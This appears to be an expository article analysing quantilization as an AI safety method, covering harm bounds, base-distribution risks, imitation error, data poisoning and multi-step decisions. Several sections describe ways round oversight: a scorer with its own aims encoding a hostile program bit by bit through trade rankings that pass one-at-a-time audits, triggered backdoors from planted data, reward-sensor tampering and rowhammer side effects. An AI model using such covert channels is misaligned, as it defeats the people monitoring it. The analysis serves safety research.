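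Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a Rényi limit of any order above 1 keeps the average score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, where a KL limit may not. They also work out the best policy under such a limit. Except when the budget is large enough to put everything on the top-scoring actions, the policy drops all actions below some threshold t and weights the rest by

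(U(a) − t)^(1/(α − 1))

At order 2, an action's weight is proportional to its lead over the threshold. As α grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero and the size of the lead matters less. In the limit, every action above the threshold has the same weight, so the policy is a quantilizer.

In the language-model experiments, higher-order limits reduced extreme scores and kept the training reward closer to the reward treated as the true one. The experiments used deliberately heavy-tailed rewards, because common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The results therefore support the proposed mechanism but are weaker evidence that current training needs the change.

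The cautious policy of Huang and colleagues also uses the order-2 form of weighting. If scores are bounded, its largest ratio grows in proportion to their range, whereas under exponential weighting the largest ratio grows exponentially. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes a penalty that adds KL to the closely related χ² divergence, with a similar effect. If two actions' scaled scores differ by 10 and the lower-scoring action keeps its base probability, the combined penalty multiplies the higher-scoring action's probability by about 8.8, while a pure KL penalty would multiply it by about 22,000.

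### KL penalties in practice

KL penalties help with ordinary reward gaming. *iADD* (2026), which trains image-generating models, reports that adding one reduced exploitation of the reward, although the result didn't perform as well as the paper's own method without a penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training language models into the phase where they start to overfit the reward, and increased the penalty step by step. The ordinary KL divergence shrank drastically, but the forward divergence fell much more slowly, and the paper concludes that the penalty isn't enough to keep training both stable and improving.

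A large forward divergence mainly means that the model has stopped doing some things the base model does. This may reduce quality, but it doesn't violate the 1/p bound, under which a policy can drop any action completely. For example, a quantilizer with p = 0.1 drops nine tenths of the base distribution, so its forward divergence is infinite. Neither experiment measures how often one-in-a-million failures occur after training, which is where a KL limit and a probability cap differ most.

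A company that has already trained a model P with a KL penalty can add a cap afterwards if it can calculate the probability of a whole output under both P and B. The system draws an output a from P and keeps it with probability min(1, 9 × B(a)/P(a)). Otherwise it replaces it with a new draw from B. Any given output a is drawn from P and kept with probability at most 9 × B(a), and the redraw from B adds at most B(a), so the total is at most 10 × B(a), regardless of how the reward model affected P.

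The drawback is that a model far from its base will usually fail this test, so the system will mostly imitate. This is likely for long responses, because small changes in the probability of each word multiply into a very large ratio for the whole text.

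## How far the guarantee depends on the base distribution

Falling back on a draw from the base distribution B is only as safe as B. The bound is 1/p times the harm that B already does, and the proof does not show that this harm is small. MIRI concedes that quantilization "depends strongly on how we specify the action distribution".

Designers have some choice about whose behavior to copy. A perfect prediction of one programmer on one morning would put nearly all its probability on a single program, leaving the scorer little to choose from, so designers copy a population instead. The population they pick determines the base cost. For example, senior engineers may leave fewer security holes than contractors working to a deadline.

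### Disasters too rare to measure

Suppose the company's engineers inspect 1,000 past programs and find none that could destroy a customer's data, a failure that would cost a million units. A sample can easily miss rare harms, so the engineers can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent (roughly 3/n for n clean inspections). At p = 0.01, the event bound then allows this failure in up to 30 percent of deployments. The base cost could be as high as 3,000 units and the ceiling as high as 300,000.

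To lower the upper bound on the disaster's probability to one in a million at p = 0.01, the company needs to know that the human rate is at most one in 100 million. Establishing that takes about 300 million clean inspections, all of them reliable. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, point out that an author can plant some vulnerabilities in code that provably cannot be detected by examining the code alone.

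A language model has one advantage over human programmers as a base distribution, because researchers can calculate the probability of an output that has never appeared. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that a small test would miss. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model responds in a specified harmful way. They transform these probabilities so that the upper end of their distribution should follow a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest values, and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

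One forecasting method uses 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest probability of harm that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would produce. In the misuse tests, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value, and 34 percent were too low. That accuracy is useful for such a large extrapolation, but a tenfold underestimate of the base probability makes the quantilizer's ceiling ten times too low. The method also requires designers to name the harm in advance and to test on the same kinds of query the model will receive in use. Nobody can estimate the base rate of a harm that hasn't been thought of, even though the 1/p bound covers it.

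### Butterfly effects

Common actions can also make the base cost large if they have large distant consequences. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. She calls the underlying problem "butterfly effects", after the idea that a butterfly's wingbeat might change the weather weeks later.

Suppose a firm's traders choose the exact second at which to send each order. Every order eventually does the outside world either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm, with equal probability, and no trader can tell which seconds lead to which. The good and harm cancel out on average, but cost can't be negative, so it counts only the harmful orders, and the base cost is 500 units. At p = 0.1 the ceiling is 5,000 units, which is useless because no order can do more than 1,000 units of harm.

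The quantilizer's behavior depends on the scorer. If the scores are unrelated to the orders' distant effects, those effects still average zero. But if the firm makes money when prices fall, the scorer may give higher scores to orders that push the market toward a crash. In the worst case, the filter keeps only harmful orders and removes the beneficial ones that had balanced them.

Even a weak negative correlation between score and effect can do damage. If scores are normally distributed and the expected effect falls steadily as the score rises, a correlation of −0.05 harms the world by an average of 88 units per order at p = 0.1. The firm would struggle to notice a correlation that small, and even if it did, it might not act, because the harm falls on other people.

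The traders were safe partly because they couldn't tell harmful seconds from beneficial ones, so they chose both equally often. A scorer that predicts consequences better than people do can select on differences that human choices never reflected. It seems reasonable for designers to count only the harms a competent person could foresee, on the grounds that the unforeseeable effects cancel, as long as the scorer can't predict those effects either, even by accident.

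Taylor's paper also proposes "targeted-impact" quantilization, which MIRI describes as requiring low impact only in some restricted domain. It is unclear how much this helps. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post that expands on her paper, argues that the proposal seems to produce the same algorithm as ordinary quantilization and asks readers to explain the improvement.

### Demonstrators who know the scorer

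The 1/p bound takes B as fixed, but a scorer can change B by influencing the demonstrators.

Suppose the company announces a bonus for programs that its reward model rates highly. The programmers soon learn that the model gives short code higher ratings, and some of them leave out the check on file names. In the next thousand programs, 40 have the security hole, compared with 2 before. The base cost rises from 0.2 to 4, so the ceiling at p = 0.1 rises from 2 to 40. If all 40 dangerous programs reach the top hundred, the company's expected cost equals that ceiling. The inequality holds before and after the bonus, but the bonus made the base distribution more dangerous before the quantilizer ranked anything.

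This can happen without anyone intending harm, because programmers who have never seen the reward model may copy the style of colleagues who got the bonus. The company can avoid the problem by collecting its demonstrations before anybody knows how it will score them, or by paying programmers on some other basis. If it does neither, it should measure the base harm again whenever it changes the scorer or the bonus.

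A system can also change its own base distribution. A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a training scheme that feeds a model's outputs back into its training data, so that its baseline for normal performance drifts upward. If the top tenth of the outputs replaces the training data three times in a row, an action can become 1,000 times as likely as it was in the original human distribution, even though each round multiplies its probability by at most ten. The model's usual behavior may then be a poor approximation of what people do.

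### Planted demonstrations

An attacker who can add programs to the collection doesn't need to influence the programmers. Suppose the attacker adds ten malicious programs to 1,000 honest ones and writes them to outscore the honest ones. The malicious programs make up about 1 percent of the collection, but at p = 0.01 they make up 99 percent of what the quantilizer selects from.

Adding honest data limits the influence of planted programs when the quantilizer draws directly from the collection. Among a million honest programs, the same ten could make up at most 0.1 percent of the selection. A trained model, however, can respond to planted data quite differently. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, although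 the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage when developers train a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

Such attacks can install a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains some trigger. Harm may remain as rare as before on ordinary inputs, but the model may misbehave most of the time when the trigger is present. The base probability of harm is then near 1, which makes the bound r/p uninformative. An average over ordinary customers is misleading in this case because the attacker decides when to use the trigger. Filtering by score may make things worse, since it removes most of the honest documents and keeps the planted ones if they score well. The experiments did not involve quantilizers, so we don't know how much worse.

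### Errors in the copy

Even with honest demonstrations, a quantilizer usually samples from a model of people and not from people. Let H be the human distribution and B the learned copy. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to the same event:

ε = max over events E of |B(E) − H(E)|

If a harm has probability r under H, its probability under B is at most r + ε. The quantilizer can multiply that by 1/p, so the limit is

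(r + ε)/p

If a harm has a human probability of one in a million and p = 0.01, a perfect copy would limit the quantilizer's probability of causing it to 1 in 10,000. With a copying error of ε = 0.001, the limit rises to (0.000001 + 0.001)/0.01, or about 10 percent. Almost all of this comes from the copying error, so the rarity of the harm among people hardly matters.

An error of 0.001 is also very hard to detect. A judge shown one output, equally likely to come from a person or from the copy, could identify its source correctly at most 50.05 percent of the time. It would take roughly four million trials to distinguish this from coin-flipping.

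The 10 percent figure assumes that the whole error falls on one harmful event and that the scorer ranks that event at the top. If the copy's errors are mostly garbled programs that don't run, an ordinary scorer will rank them too low to be selected. The dangerous errors are those the scorer rates highly, and a scorer trained only on human work may give strange outputs almost any rating.

A better guarantee needs a limit on ratios. If the copy never gives any action more than K times its human probability, so that B(a) ≤ K × H(a), then

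S(a) ≤ B(a)/p ≤ (K/p) × H(a)

The harm's probability is now at most K × r/p, which is 1 in 5,000 when K = 2. By the same argument, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most K/p times the human's expected cost.

Limits on ratios can be combined by multiplying them, but KL limits can't be combined this way. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that a system and a trusted policy can both be very close to an imitator in KL divergence while the system is infinitely far from the trusted policy. In its example, the imitator occasionally takes an action that the trusted policy never takes, so the system can occasionally take it too.

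Ordinary training doesn't supply a useful K, because it penalizes the copy only for giving low probability to things people did. If the copy spreads one thousandth of its probability over things people never do, its average training loss rises by only about 0.001 nats per action (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the largest ratio of the copy's probability to the human probability becomes infinite.

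### Why an imitator keeps inhuman options open

Some of this error comes from careful reasoning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* considers an ideal Bayesian imitator, which starts with a huge set of candidate descriptions of the demonstrator. The imitator initially gives more weight to shorter descriptions, then shifts weight toward those that predict the demonstrations well.

For any candidate that predicts people accurately, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Their predictions so far are the same, so no demonstration can favor one over the other. If the second takes Δ more bits to describe, the imitator must give it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives some probability to ruthless reward-seeking, even if no person would ever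 behave that way.

More demonstrations help very little. They rule out the events that have already occurred, but simple new events keep occurring. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The paper applies this argument to systems with a KL limit, which can adopt the inhuman behavior completely if their total budget is about Δ bits. A quantilizer making one decision is more limited, because it can multiply the behavior's probability by at most 1/p. If the imitator gives the behavior a probability of 2^(−10), a quantilizer with p = 0.01 can raise that to about 10 percent. If the probability is 2^(−40), the same quantilizer can raise it only to about 1 in 11 billion. But 2^(−Δ) is only a lower bound on the imitator's probability, so a large Δ doesn't prove that a quantilizer is safe. A system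 that quantilizes again at every step can also multiply the probability by up to 1/p each time.

The paper then tests part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The system played a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral as both the student and the base policy, and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total KL budget of 20 nats, the system learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing back. With 10 nats, it did this less consistently.

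A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The researchers think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 relevant human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. The base model, Mixtral, apparently made this behavior more likely than it is among humans. The researchers didn't measure how often humans do this, though, and they dropped one of the four 10-nat runs because it had learned too little. If Mixtral's probability for silence was 1 in 22,000, a quantilizer with p = 0.01 could have raised it to about 1 in 220.

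### Copies that stay below the human probability

Designers could aim for a small K directly by making the imitator underestimate the probabilities of actions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one model assigns an action a probability of 0.001 and another 0.00001, the imitator uses 0.00001. When the models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human to act.

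If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never takes an action by itself more often than the human would, so K = 1 for those actions. The designers can make it very likely that the true model is included by counting models with quite low weight as plausible, but the imitator then asks more questions. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million candidate models, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. The full method requires far too much computation for a language model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests approximating it with a collection of separately trained models, but expresses reservations about recommending this where a catastrophe is possible, since the collection might leave out the model that matters.

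Kalai and colleagues do something similar with whole language models, some of which may be malicious. Their method, consensus sampling, assumes that at least s of k models are safe, but it doesn't require identifying which ones. In each round, the system draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each of the k models assigns to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it returns no output.

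The probability of any harmful event is then at most R times its average probability under the s safest models. Suppose three of five models each have a one-in-a-million chance of the harm, the other two have backdoors, and R = 10. The combined system's chance is at most 1 in 100,000. A quantilizer that used the combined system as its base, with abstention as one of the possible outputs, would raise this bound to 1 in 1,000 at p = 0.01. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least three of the five models to defeat the protection.

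The main weakness is that even harmless models may put their probability on different outputs, in which case the system often gives no answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that tracks these failures and excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a particular task. Neither version protects against a flaw that all the models share, such as one learned from the same public data.

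### Copying before or after the filter

Filtered imitation reverses the order, with the filter first and the copying second. If the filter respects the cap, a harm with human probability r has probability at most r/p among the kept demonstrations. If the trained model is within a total variation distance of ε′ from the selected distribution, the limit is

r/p + ε′

The term ε′ is not divided by p, because nothing selects among the model's outputs afterwards. The limits below are for r = 0.000001 and p = 0.01.

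| Method | Limit on the harm's probability |
|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 0.01% |
| Copy with K = 2, then filter | 0.02% |
| Filter, then copy with ε′ = 0.001 | 0.11% |
| Copy with ε = 0.001, then filter | 10% |

Training last gives the better limit even if its copying error is nearly 100 times that of the other order. The error may well be larger, because the model learns from only a hundredth of the data.

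The model can also generalize to actions that nobody demonstrated. Suppose the kept programs average 40 lines, and the model learns that good programs are short. On a new task, it may write 20 lines and leave out a check that all of the demonstrators included. The 1/p bound doesn't cover this effect of the scorer, because the bound multiplies the probability that a human would write the program, and here that probability was zero. A small ε′ would limit how often this happens, but testing on familiar tasks gives little evidence about ε′ on new ones.

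### The case that a human-like base is safe enough

These objections concern worst cases, and there is good reason to think ordinary cases are much milder. The disasters that most worry designers result from actions people almost never take, and many require a long series of unusual steps. MIRI gives the example of a system that reduces cancer deaths by making another fatal illness more common. A person asked to cure cancer would hardly ever try this, so a faithful imitator would hardly ever propose it, however highly the scorer rated it.

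Society also has more evidence about how people behave than any one company has in its demonstrations. If a country's programmers release 10 million programs a year and five of them cause a certain kind of disaster, the base rate is about 1 in 2 million. At p = 0.1, the upper bound on the quantilizer's rate is 1 in 200,000. Insurers and regulators already keep such records for some kinds of accident, and using them doesn't require inspecting 300 million programs. Kalai and colleagues likewise argue that a multiplicative increase in risk is tolerable for harms that a safe model would be extremely unlikely to pursue.

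The evidence on imitators is also partly reassuring. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* acknowledges that simple inhuman behaviors are fairly unlikely under direct sampling from the imitator, and that they become a problem when a system seeks them out. Another language model compared the conversations and chose the plain base model's over the 10-nat system's about 85 percent of the time. A quantilizer with p = 0.1 stays much closer to direct sampling than that system did.

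This case is persuasive for familiar tasks with good accident records and a moderate p, but weaker when the company wants something that people rarely achieve. To get a program that only one programmer in a million could write, the company would need a p close to one in a million, and the quantilizer could then make a harm nearly a million times as likely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* adds that harder selection may favor outputs from stranger sources, such as a model's imitation of a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist.

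A commenter on that post expects the filtering factor to matter less than an unsafe training distribution. This is probably right for the moderate values of p that most uses would need. Halving the base harm lowers the bound as much as doubling p does, and the company doesn't have to make the filter less selective.

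## Repeated decisions and harms that depend on their combination

The 1/p bound covers a single draw from the base distribution, but most systems act many times. Suppose the company stops ranking whole programs. It builds the upload service through 20 design decisions in a row, and a quantilizer with p = 0.5 filters the options at each one. The quantilizer at most doubles the probability of any option at any step. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the factors multiply:

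S(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ B(a₁, …, a_T)/p^T

With p = 0.5 and T = 20, the factor (1/p)^T is 2^20, or 1,048,576, and a bad scorer can reach it. If programmers choose each of two options half the time at every step, a quantilizer with p = 0.5 always takes the option with the higher score. If the scorer gives the wrong option the higher score at all 20 steps, the quantilizer is certain to write a program whose base probability is about one in a million. With p = 0.1, the cap over 20 decisions is 10^20.

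Ranking whole programs returns the cap to 1/p. Carey treats video games this way. For his theorems to apply to a task with many steps, the "action" has to be the player's entire policy (the rule that picks a move in every situation), and rewards have to be totalled over the whole game.

Filtering each step raises the score with far fewer draws than filtering whole sequences. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares the two approaches for sequences whose reward is the average over their steps. The number of whole sequences a system must draw grows exponentially with their length. Suppose each of 100 steps succeeds half the time and the designers want 90 successes. If the system draws four options at each step and keeps the best, it gets about 94. If it draws whole sequences until one has 90 successes, it needs about 65 quadrillion draws on average. But the cap for four draws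 per step is 4^100, or about 10^60.

The company could keep the total cap at 10 by filtering each step very lightly. Over 20 steps this requires p = 0.891, so the filter drops only the worst 11 percent of options each time. If the scores of the steps are independent, normally distributed and add up, this raises the total score by 0.94 standard deviations. Filtering whole programs to the top tenth has the same cap and raises the score by 1.755 standard deviations. The company could also filter only the decisions that matter most. If it filters three decisions at p = 0.2 and imitates the other 17, the cap is 125.

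### Two games

In Taylor's example with two decisions, a player names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and earns that many points. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random, and p = 0.125.

A quantilizer that ranks pairs of numbers by their total keeps the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, because these make up an eighth of all pairs. A quantilizer that filters each game separately keeps the pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875, which make up only 1/64 of all pairs.

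Now suppose harm occurs exactly when both numbers are at least 0.875. The probability of this under the base distribution is 1/64. All of the harmful pairs pass the filter on pairs and make up an eighth of the pairs that remain, so harm becomes 8 times as likely. With separate filters, every remaining pair is harmful, so harm becomes 64 times as likely.

| Method | Average total score | Largest increase in any probability |
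|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.000 | 1 |
| Each game separately, p = 0.354 | 1.646 | 8 |
| Pairs, p = 0.125 | 1.667 | 8 |
| Each game separately, p = 0.125 | 1.875 | 64 |
| Pairs, p = 1/64 | 1.882 | 64 |

At p = 0.125 the separate filters score higher than the filter on pairs, but only because they have a cap of 64. When the caps are equal, the filter on pairs scores slightly higher, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies.

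### When the smaller factor survives

The smaller factor does hold for separate filters if the total cost is the sum of a cost for each decision. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and the 1/p bound applies to each part:

E_S[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ (E_B[c₁] + E_B[c₂] + … + E_B[c_T])/p

This also requires that the base behavior at each decision not depend on what the system did earlier. Suppose the company deploys a separate program for each of 20 unrelated customers, and a dangerous program harms only the customer who gets it. Random deployment causes an expected 20 × 0.2 = 4 units of harm, so a quantilizer with p = 0.1 causes at most 40 in expectation. The chance that at least one customer gets a dangerous program rises from 3.9 percent with random deployment to at most 33 percent with the quantilizer, a factor of about 8.5.

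Some harms occur only when two decisions combine. One program might let strangers write files to a folder, and another might run every file it finds there. If 1 percent of the programs written for each purpose have the relevant fault, both faults occur together in 1 of 10,000 random deployments. A quantilizer with p = 0.1 that chooses each program separately can make each fault 10 times as likely, so the pair can occur in 1 of 100 deployments, which is 1/p² times as often.

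Taylor left open whether a condition weaker than additive costs would make separate filtering acceptable. The two-program case suggests one. If the base decisions are independent and the total cost is a sum of terms that each involve at most k decisions, the factor is at most (1/p)^k, however many decisions there are. For a thousand decisions at p = 0.1 and harms that involve at most two decisions, it is at most 100 instead of 10^1,000. But the designers have to know k, and a harm nobody has thought of could involve any number of decisions.

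### Trades that spell out a program

Taylor illustrates this with a system that trades shares. Every minute it buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. A computer elsewhere, unknown to the designers, records the trades in a file, writing 0 for a purchase and 1 for a sale. After a million trades, which take nearly two years, the computer runs the file as a program. If the file happens to contain the source code of a hostile AI, this starts the AI.

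No single trade does harm. Since the base probability of a sale is one half, the system can at most double it. A designer who assumed that the total cost is the sum of the costs of individual trades would conclude that the system is at most twice as harmful as random trading.

The actual factor can be very large even when the harmful program is far shorter than a million bits. An eight-character command that erases a disk takes only 64 bits. If the first 64 trades have to encode that command, random trading produces it with a probability of about 1 in 18 quintillion, while a quantilizer that filters each trade at p = 0.5 could produce it every time. Even p = 0.9, which discards only the lowest-scoring tenth at each trade, allows about 850 times the base probability. A quantilizer that ranked whole sequences of trades at p = 0.5 could at most double the base probability.

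A scorer that is wrong by accident would probably never lead to the command. If it misjudges trades because it misreads price charts, its errors have no connection with the file, so the pattern of trades is no more likely to match the 64 bits than a series of coin flips. Trial and error wouldn't help either, because training can reward the command only after it has appeared at least once. Taylor's intuition is that filtering decisions independently is usually not dangerous, and she doesn't expect it to produce this outcome. She uses the example only to refute the general assumption that costs add up.

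However, a scorer that has its own aims and knows about the file can work out which bit comes next and rank selling above buying whenever that bit is a 1. In most minutes the two trades are about equally profitable, so the sequence costs little money and each ranking looks reasonable by itself. An auditor who checks trades one at a time would find nothing wrong. The scorer can do this through its rankings alone, without permission to trade or access to the other computer.

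The argument about accidental errors applies only to harms that require a detailed pattern. A scorer with a slight but constant preference for selling would make the system sell every minute, so it would always produce the run of 20 sales that random trading produces about once in a million attempts. If a long run of sales sets off automatic selling by other firms, an ordinary bias is enough to cause a crash. The repeated silence in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* was also a simple pattern.

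### When actions change later situations

The bound for additive costs assumed that earlier actions don't affect later decisions, but they often do. Suppose engineers skip a server's nightly backup one night in ten, regardless of what happened on earlier nights. A scorer that counts only storage costs rates skipping above backing up. With p = 0.2, a quantilizer that decides each night separately skips half the time, five times as often as the engineers do.

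The harm from a disk failure depends on how old the latest backup is. Under the engineers, the server has gone five or more nights without a backup 0.001 percent of the time. Under the quantilizer, this is true about 3.1 percent of the time, 3,125 times as often. The total cost is a sum over nights, because each night's cost depends only on that night's state, but the quantilizer makes the costly state more frequent.

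Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to such cases in a post that GreaterWrong dates to 12 April 2018. Her setting is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Let Z_B(s) be the share of time that the base policy spends in state s, and Z_S(s) the share for the new policy. (Later times can count for less.) Let M be the largest value of Z_S(s)/Z_B(s) in any state. If each state has a fixed cost that is never negative, then

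expected cost under the new policy ≤ M × expected cost under the base policy

The proof is the same as for a single decision, except that it uses time spent in states instead of probabilities of actions. M replaces 1/p, and the guarantee for true quality becomes the average score minus k × M, where k is the scorer's average overestimate under the base policy. Kosoy also proves that no better guarantee is possible from this information, because an adversary could put all the cost in the state with the largest ratio.

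For the nightly quantilizer, M is at least 3,125. A policy that plans ahead can save as much on storage with a far better guarantee. Suppose it makes a backup every other night. Like the nightly quantilizer, it skips half of all nights, but the latest backup is never more than one night old when the policy decides each evening. The backup is one night old on half of those evenings, compared with 9 percent under the engineers, so M is about 5.6.

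Kosoy's best policy is the one with the highest guarantee. In general it isn't a draw from the top fraction, because a policy can't freely choose its shares of time. For example, the server can reach a fifth night without a backup only after a fourth. When the weight on later rewards shrinks by a constant factor at each step, some best policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to randomize, unlike an ordinary maximizer. The time needed to compute such a policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. But the designers need a full description of the states and how actions lead from one to another.

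That description also determines which harms the guarantee covers. In the trading example, if the state includes the contents of the file, a limit on M prevents the dangerous file from appearing more than M times as often as it would under random trading. If the state includes only prices and shareholdings, the cost isn't a function of the state, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. Designers who don't know about the other computer will leave its file out of the state. A filter on whole sequences of trades protects against the dangerous file even when they do.

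Filtering whole policies has its own weakness, which *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. If there are many routes to the shower, the highest-scoring policies may all lead there, and a random draw among them only determines the route. The 1/p bound still holds, but if the share of base policies that visit the shower is at least p, the bound allows the quantilizer to visit it with certainty.

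The paper's remedy is to choose policies that earn their observed reward in separate sets of states, so a single faulty shower can support only one candidate policy. The agent then draws one of these states at random and follows the corresponding policy. Doing this exactly would require estimating the value of every policy that depends only on the current state, and the paper offers the method for theoretical purposes only.

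### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

A forum post dated 16 November 2021 on GreaterWrong argues that a quantilizer is equivalent to an unrestricted optimizer that can output only log₂(1/p) bits, give or take a constant. At p = 0.001, this is about 10 bits. The post adds that MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were generally not satisfied with the idea, and concludes that quantilizers are a failure too.

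The argument is that the optimizer and the quantilizer can each match the other. The optimizer can match the quantilizer by choosing from a fixed list of random draws from the base distribution and outputting the number of its choice. With 1,024 draws, that number takes 10 bits, and the list will often include something from the top thousandth. The quantilizer can match the optimizer because, if 10 bits are enough to describe a strategy, about one random strategy in 1,024 will be that strategy, so a quantilizer with p near 0.001 can select it.

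The second half of the objection depends on the base distribution. Random signals sent to the motors of a coffee-making robot will almost always make it twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer would need an extremely small p to produce any coffee. If people instead steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, a quantilizer that keeps the top quarter of their attempts should do better than they do. It is equivalent to a human imitator plus 2 bits of optimization, which only help to choose among things that people would do.

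The first half of the argument holds for any base distribution, including a human one. This optimizer is best-of-N sampling, and for the upload service its 10 bits pick one program out of 1,024 that human programmers might have written. Its match to the top thousandth isn't exact, because there is a 36 percent chance that none of the 1,024 draws comes from that top thousandth. Three more bits allow 8,192 draws and reduce that chance to about 0.03 percent.

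The second half of the objection fails when the base distribution is human. "Delete every customer's photographs" is a short instruction, but programmers almost never write a program that does this. If one in a billion of their programs does, a quantilizer with p = 0.001 will produce such a program at most once in a million times. An optimizer that could send any 10-bit command straight to the server might delete the photographs every time. The objection is therefore right about how much the scorer influences the choice, but the harm this influence can do depends on what it selects from, which for a quantilizer is the base distribution.

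The two designs may also differ in ways that can't be seen in the output. A very capable scorer might affect the world through its own computation, for example by accessing memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighboring memory cells (a rowhammer attack). The 1/p bound covers the action the quantilizer selects but not the side effects of scoring it.

Counting in bits makes repeated decisions easier to track, because the bit allowances add across decisions while the caps multiply. Filtering each of T decisions gives the scorer up to T × log₂(1/p) bits of influence. If a trader filters at p = 0.5, the scorer gets up to one bit per trade, so 64 trades can carry a 64-bit command. At p = 0.001, a hundred decisions allow about 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, which is enough for a short program.
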